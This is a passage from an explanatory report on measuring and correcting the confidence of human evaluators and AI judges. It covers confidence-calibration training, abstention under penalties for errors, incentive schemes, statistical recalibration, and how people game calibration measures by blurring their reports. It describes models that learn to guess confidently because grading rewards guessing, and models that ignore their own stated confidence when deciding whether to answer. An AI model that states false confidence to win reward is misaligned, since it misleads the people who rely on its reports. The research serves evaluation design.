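After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. Its calibration error fell on familiar questions because it got many more of them right. On other questions, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse. Ordinary training on mathematics similarly raised the calibration error on other subjects from 0.45 to 0.49, while RLCR lowered it to 0.25.

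RLCR almost eliminated miscalibration on the familiar kind of question and improved resolution on both kinds. But the remaining error of 0.21 on the other kind is about as large as Ruth's 20 points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

The researchers also told the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, which is similar to asking a person to reflect. This reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34 on the familiar kind of question and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the others.

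Training a model changes the system that produces its confidence, whereas paying a person may change only what the person reports. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings so that high-scoring reports become more likely, which does not require the model to understand the scoring rule.

Some of the improvement may still be in how the model reports its confidence. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.50 on the familiar kind of question, but the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers had an AUC of 0.72. The model already had information about its errors, and RLCR may have taught it to state that information, much as a scoring rule could lead Ruth to report doubts she had left out by rounding up her confidence. On other questions, RLCR's stated confidence had a higher AUC than those probabilities (0.68 against 0.60), which suggests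 that training did more than improve reporting.

RLCR works only where someone can check the answers, the same limit that scoring rules face with human raters.

### Whether models abstain when errors cost points

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make confident false statements partly because training and testing reward guessing. Under accuracy-only grading, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is then worth 0.05 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. They propose changing how the most influential existing tests are scored, because adding separate tests for false statements would leave the reward for guessing in place.

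A test can also state its penalty in the instructions. If the penalty for an error is 3 points, the formula for the abstention threshold implies that a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that the preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty as 2 points, which would put the threshold at 67%.

The same paper tests open models with several versions of the rule. One version awards 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and nothing for an error, which also sets the threshold at 75%. A model that applies the threshold should abstain on the same questions under both versions, but a model that merely abstains more when the instructions mention a penalty might not.

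*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 leading models in which a model could lose 100 points for an error, so it should answer only when it is at least 99% sure.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Their average scores fell below zero, particularly on the harder tests. Explicitly telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer did not solve the problem.

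The wording of an instruction can greatly affect how often a model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain on multiple-choice questions whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. With a prompt written for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made the model abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. The main experiment used the most effective paraphrase, so it shows how the model behaves under favorable instructions.

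The argument about grading concerns what models learn from repeated rewards, so these results do not refute it. A model trained to guess may keep guessing even when it is told in a single prompt that wrong answers are penalized. The RLCR results fit this view, since changing the reward during training made the model's confidence more accurate, and did so far more than asking the model to reflect. That study did not measure abstention, however. A direct test would train otherwise identical models under the old and new scoring, then compare which questions they decline to answer.

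Until models follow such instructions reliably, an employer who uses one as a judge should not count on a stated penalty to make it decline to judge hard cases. The employer can instead measure the model's confidence in each case and send those below a cutoff to a person, as Jain and colleagues did.

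## Designing and testing an incentive scheme for evaluators

Before paying an evaluator to be better calibrated, an employer should test her on items with known answers and run a small randomized trial to find out why her confidence is wrong. The employer can then choose a remedy. Sometimes the cheapest one is to correct her stated confidence afterward instead of trying to improve her calibration. Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure on people who evaluate AI systems, so much of it is based on findings from other tasks.

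### What misplaced confidence costs

Suppose a wrong label costs Ruth's employer $20, an expert review costs $4, and the expert is always right. If a verdict has probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs 20(1 − *p*) dollars on average. That is more than $4 whenever *p* is below 0.8, so the employer should send those cases to the expert. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove the general rule for calibrated confidence:

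Cutoff = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

Ruth says she is 90% confident, so an employer who believes her expects errors to cost $2 per case and accepts her verdicts without review. But she is right only 70% of the time, so her errors cost $6 per case, more than the $4 a review would have cost.

The table compares her with her three colleagues, who are also right 70% of the time. In the last column, the employer knows how often each person is right at each level of confidence.

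| Evaluator | Cost per case, confidence taken at face value | Cost per case, confidence corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $6 | $4 |
| Owen | $4 | $4 |
| Petra | $5 | $4 |
| Iris | $3 | $3 |

Correcting Ruth's confidence saves $2 per case. Giving her Iris's resolution would save another $1, which is the most the employer should pay per case for training that achieves it. A tool that raised her accuracy to 85% would save just as much, even if she still couldn't tell which verdicts were wrong.

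These figures leave out wages. Once all of Ruth's cases go to an expert, her verdicts no longer affect the result, so the employer should help her improve or give her easier cases. The figures also depend on the expert's accuracy. An expert who is wrong 10% of the time costs $4 plus $2 in errors, which is no cheaper than accepting Ruth's verdicts.

### Testing evaluators on realistic items

The test items must be as hard as the real work. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, note that people taking quizzes with two options per question are commonly overconfident when they get about 60% right and underconfident when they get about 80% right. This may be because they expect a certain difficulty and don't adjust enough. The pattern rules out easy tests, such as the golden questions that Liu and colleagues recommend for checking whether raters are careful.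 It is better to test Ruth on a random sample of real cases, which an expert judges after she does.

The 95% margin of error for Ruth's success rate is about 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/*n*), where *n* is the number of scored items. With 323 items, the margin is five percentage points, which puts her rate between 65% and 75%, clearly below the 80% cutoff. With 81 items, it is ten points, which puts her rate only just below the cutoff. These counts are for a single level of confidence, so if Ruth used five levels, the employer would need about as many items at each.

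If Ruth were really right 90% of the time, each check would cost $4 and avoid an average of $2 in errors, so 323 checks would lose a net $646. Since she is right only 70% of the time, the checks save more than they cost.

Resolution is harder to measure. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compared 17 measures by scoring each person's odd- and even-numbered items separately. The two scores correlated at 0.86 on average with 100 items, but at only 0.42 with 50. Scores also varied from day to day, and even with 400 items, the meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratio had a reliability across days of only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of average confidence stayed above 0.86. One session can therefore show that Ruth is habitually confident, but is a poor basis for ranking evaluators by resolution. Common measures such as AUC and gamma also rise when items get easier,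 so all evaluators should judge the same items.

### Finding the cause with a randomized trial

The test measures how far off Ruth's confidence is, but doesn't identify the cause. To investigate that, the employer can randomly vary three things across evaluators: payment for accurate confidence under a proper scoring rule, feedback on results after each batch, and the option to pass a case on. If the employer randomizes each one separately, every comparison can use all the evaluators. The employer should also record how long each evaluator spends on each case.

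| Result | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Payment lowers confidence but doesn't change time or accuracy | Evaluators were reporting more confidence than they had | A simpler way to report doubt |
| Payment raises time and accuracy | Evaluators were rushing | More time, or pay for accuracy on checked items |
| Payment raises time but not accuracy | Evaluators lack knowledge or evidence | Better evidence, tools or training |
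| Feedback lowers confidence equally in right and wrong verdicts | Evaluators didn't know their success rate | Regular feedback, or correction of their stated confidence |
| Evaluators pass on cases, and the verdicts they keep are more accurate | They had useful doubts | Keep the option to pass |
| Evaluators pass on cases, but the verdicts they keep are no more accurate | They can't tell which verdicts are wrong | Better evidence or tools, and another way to choose cases for review |

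The first result could have other explanations. Risk-averse people also lower their reports when money depends on them, even if their unpaid reports were honest. To see whether the payment distorts answers, the employer can add a few questions that state the probability, like those in the urn experiments, and pay for them in the same way. A stake can also change how confident people feel, but in Lebreton's perception experiments that shift was only 1 to 3 points, too small to explain a fall of 20 points.

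The number of evaluators matters more than the number of items each one judges. Suppose overconfidence varies among evaluators with a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, the employer needs about 35 people in each if the difference is 10 points, and about 140 in each if it is 5. A smaller team could switch payment on and off in randomly chosen weeks, but this design wouldn't work for feedback, because people remember what they learned.

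If evaluators are hiding doubt, rewording the question may help. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, advises managers to ask "How sure are you?" instead of "Are you sure?", which invites a yes. It also recommends recording people's estimates before anyone knows the outcome. This advice is general, and nobody has tested it on AI evaluators.

Remedies for overconfidence should go only to people who are overconfident. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a 2024 study by Kelly and Mandel in which calibration training helped overconfident intelligence analysts but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks.

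### Correcting confidence from a person's record

If Ruth does believe her 90%, the employer can still correct it using her record, a process called statistical recalibration. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a simple method that replaces each stated probability with the share of earlier judgments at that probability that proved right. If Ruth has been right on 70 of 100 verdicts at 90%, the employer reads her next 90% as 70%. If that verdict is also right, the employer reads the following 90% as 71/101, or 70.3%.

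Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by the amount of the miscalibration, even if outcomes follow no stable pattern. Ruth's score would fall from 0.25 to 0.21.

The method can't add resolution. Foster and Hart describe forecasting as sorting cases into bins and labeling each bin. Recalibration corrects the labels but doesn't change the sorting, so Ruth's wrong verdicts stay in the same bin as her right ones.

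Someone who uses many levels of confidence may have too few verdicts at each for this method. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, discuss a formula that fits one curve to the whole record. It uses odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log(corrected odds) = *γ* × log(stated odds) + *τ*

A *γ* below 1 moves confidence toward 50%, a *γ* above 1 moves it away, and *τ* shifts all confidence levels up or down. With *τ* at zero, a *γ* of about 0.39 turns Ruth's 90% into 70%. The same *γ* would turn 99% into about 85%, but that is a guess, since she has never said 99%.

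The same correction may not suit everyone on a team. Han and Budescu fitted a version of this formula to economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank. In hindsight, most forecasts should have been less extreme, but a minority should have been much more extreme. Some of that variation was luck, because each fit used only one outcome.

A correction for one kind of question may also fail on another. Suppose Ruth gives each of four possible explanations for an error a 25% chance. If the employer lowered every 25% to 20%, the total would be only 80%. Kadane and Fischhoff prove that if people's probabilities are consistent, any correction that is based only on the stated number and changes some of them will make some sets of probabilities inconsistent. The employer can avoid this problem by correcting only Ruth's stated chance of being right and assigning the remainder to her chance of being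 wrong.

The record also goes out of date, for example when an AI model starts producing more persuasive errors, so the employer should keep checking a random sample of her work. Checking only the cases she passes on would reveal nothing about the verdicts she keeps.

### How evaluators may respond to a correction

Recalibration works only while a stated "90%" corresponds to the same accuracy as when the correction was fitted. If Ruth learns of the correction and starts giving an accurate 70%, the formula above would lower it to 58%.

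Supervisors have adjusted in this way when companies corrected their ratings of employees. *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* studied a multinational whose committees changed 25% of ratings, mostly downward. The changes made supervisors' ratings more consistent with one another but bunched them near the middle. According to a summary of the study, Strategic Finance's *employee appraisals and the calibration process*, supervisors generally changed their later ratings in the direction of the correction. They were rating employees' performance rather than their own confidence, but their adjustment suggests that a correction should rely on recent judgments.

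Ruth might instead exaggerate more to make up for the discount. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, 120 people advising a client about which urn held a coin overstated the strength of their evidence, and did so more when the client was ignoring them. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, found that people who wanted to seem well informed were more truthful when their assessors assumed they were telling the truth. Neither experiment tested a statistical correction, but both suggest that openly discounting Ruth's confidence could make her less honest. If she said 99% every time, her record would soon show that she was right 70% of the time. The harm would last if someone with Iris's resolution started saying 99% about everything, because her ratings would no longer separate good verdicts from doubtful ones.

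An evaluator can also make her ratings less informative while staying calibrated. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, show that a forecaster who replaces different honest forecasts with their average can still pass a calibration test. Suppose Iris earns more for each case she keeps, and the employer accepts verdicts she rates at 80% or above. She can add 16 of her 50% cases to the 50 she is 90% sure of and rate all 66 at 80%. She will be right on about 53 of them, or 80%, so she looks perfectly calibrated. But the average cost per case rises from $3 to $3.96. To prevent this, the employer should pay her the same whether she keeps a case or passes it on.

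Paying people for a low measured calibration error would also encourage blurring. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that under all earlier measures, someone who replaces every report with her average report never gets a worse score and often gets a better one. If Iris honestly reports 90% on 50 cases and 50% on another 50, luck alone will produce an average gap of about 4.5 points between her confidence and her accuracy. If she says 70% every time, the average gap falls to 3.3 points, but her ratings can't help anyone choose which cases to review.

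*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes another option for people who see their results as they go. Suppose an evaluator has been right on only 60 of 100 verdicts she gave with 70% confidence. She can report 70% confidence on the next 33 cases she is certain of, which brings her record to 93 out of 133, or 70%.

Hartline and colleagues devised a calibration measure that does reward honesty when the employer scores all the reports together. But the Brier score is a better basis for pay because it rewards both honesty and resolution. The employer can still use calibration error to diagnose problems, as long as nobody's pay depends on it.

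Evaluators should not help set their own corrections either. *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings* found that supervisors who helped adjust their own employees' ratings used the process strategically.

### Applying the procedure to different evaluators

The procedure works for RLHF raters as it does for Ruth, provided that experts can establish the right answer. When a choice is a matter of taste, the employer can measure a rater's consistency but not their calibration.

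An employer can test red-teamers by planting flaws in a system and counting how many they find. Suppose a red-teamer finds 12 of 20. Her detection rate is 60%, but with so few flaws the 95% range runs from about 36% to 81%. If the chance of a serious flaw was 50% before her search, finding none lowers it to somewhere between 39% and 16%. Even that range is too optimistic if the planted flaws are easier to find than real ones. She should also state how likely each report is to be valid and how likely it is that she missed something, so that the employer can build a record of her estimates.

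Evaluators who use AI should record a verdict and a confidence level before they see the AI's answer. The employer can then keep separate records for cases where the evaluator agreed with the AI and cases where they disagreed. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) studied AI agents whose stated probabilities drifted toward the previous speaker's. A correction that also took the previous message into account recovered nearly all the lost performance. A similar correction might work for people who drift toward an AI's answer, but this is untested. Making the AI's confidence accurate may not be enough. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that calibrating a model's probabilities brought people's decisions into line with them only when combined with a correction for how people perceive probabilities.

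Employers should not assume that AI models will choose a sensible cutoff for referring cases to review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a loan would be approved, and told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. GPT-5-mini referred half its cases for review when that accuracy was about 53%, and Llama 4 Maverick did so when it was 92%. When the researchers told a small Qwen model that an error cost four times as much as a review, it made the lower-cost choice 64% of the time, up from 62%. Also letting it reason at length raised this to 79%. Training it to calculate the expected costs made it almost perfect, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made the right choice about 84% of the time, because it had learned to apply the cutoff but could not reliably estimate its own accuracy.

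The employer can instead set the cutoff from labeled examples. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) did this for models that judged factual answers. Each model first used its own knowledge, searched the web if it was too uncertain, and abstained if it was still too uncertain. The researchers chose cutoffs that kept the upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts below a target. Using the upper limit guards against relying on a small sample. Even if a model makes no errors on 29 accepted verdicts, its true error rate could be as high as 9.8% at 95% confidence.

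The mathematical guarantee covers cutoffs fixed in advance. Choosing the best cutoffs from the same examples weakens it, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version. Their target limits the average error rate but doesn't necessarily minimize cost. A 20% limit would allow Iris's 66 merged cases, although 16 of them would be cheaper to review.

A confidence cutoff is useless if a judge's confidence is no higher when it is right than when it is wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that every model judge tested was confident when judging prose without a reference answer, but did little better than chance. The paper's method sets the cutoff using labeled items from the work the judge will do.

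| Evaluator | Recommended choice | Failure to watch for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF raters | Check a random sample of hard cases, score confidence only where experts can settle the answer, and correct it from each rater's record | Raters copy the majority, or easy test items hide overconfidence on hard ones | Inferred from quizzes, forecasting and theory |
| Red-teamers | Pay for a documented search as well as valid findings, and test detection with planted flaws | The company treats a weak search as evidence of safety, or pays for a flood of doubtful reports | Mostly inferred; the curl project is direct evidence of doubtful reports to a software bounty |
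| Evaluators with AI help | Record their own verdict first, show evidence before any AI verdict, and keep separate records for agreement and disagreement | Evaluators follow wrong AI verdicts with high confidence | Direct for showing evidence without a verdict, though the benefit faded on the hardest cases as raters gained practice; inferred for the rest |
| Model judges | Set a cutoff on labeled items from the same work and send uncertain cases to a person | The judge repeats the same error confidently, or the work changes after the employer sets the cutoff | Direct for factual questions; inferred for other work |
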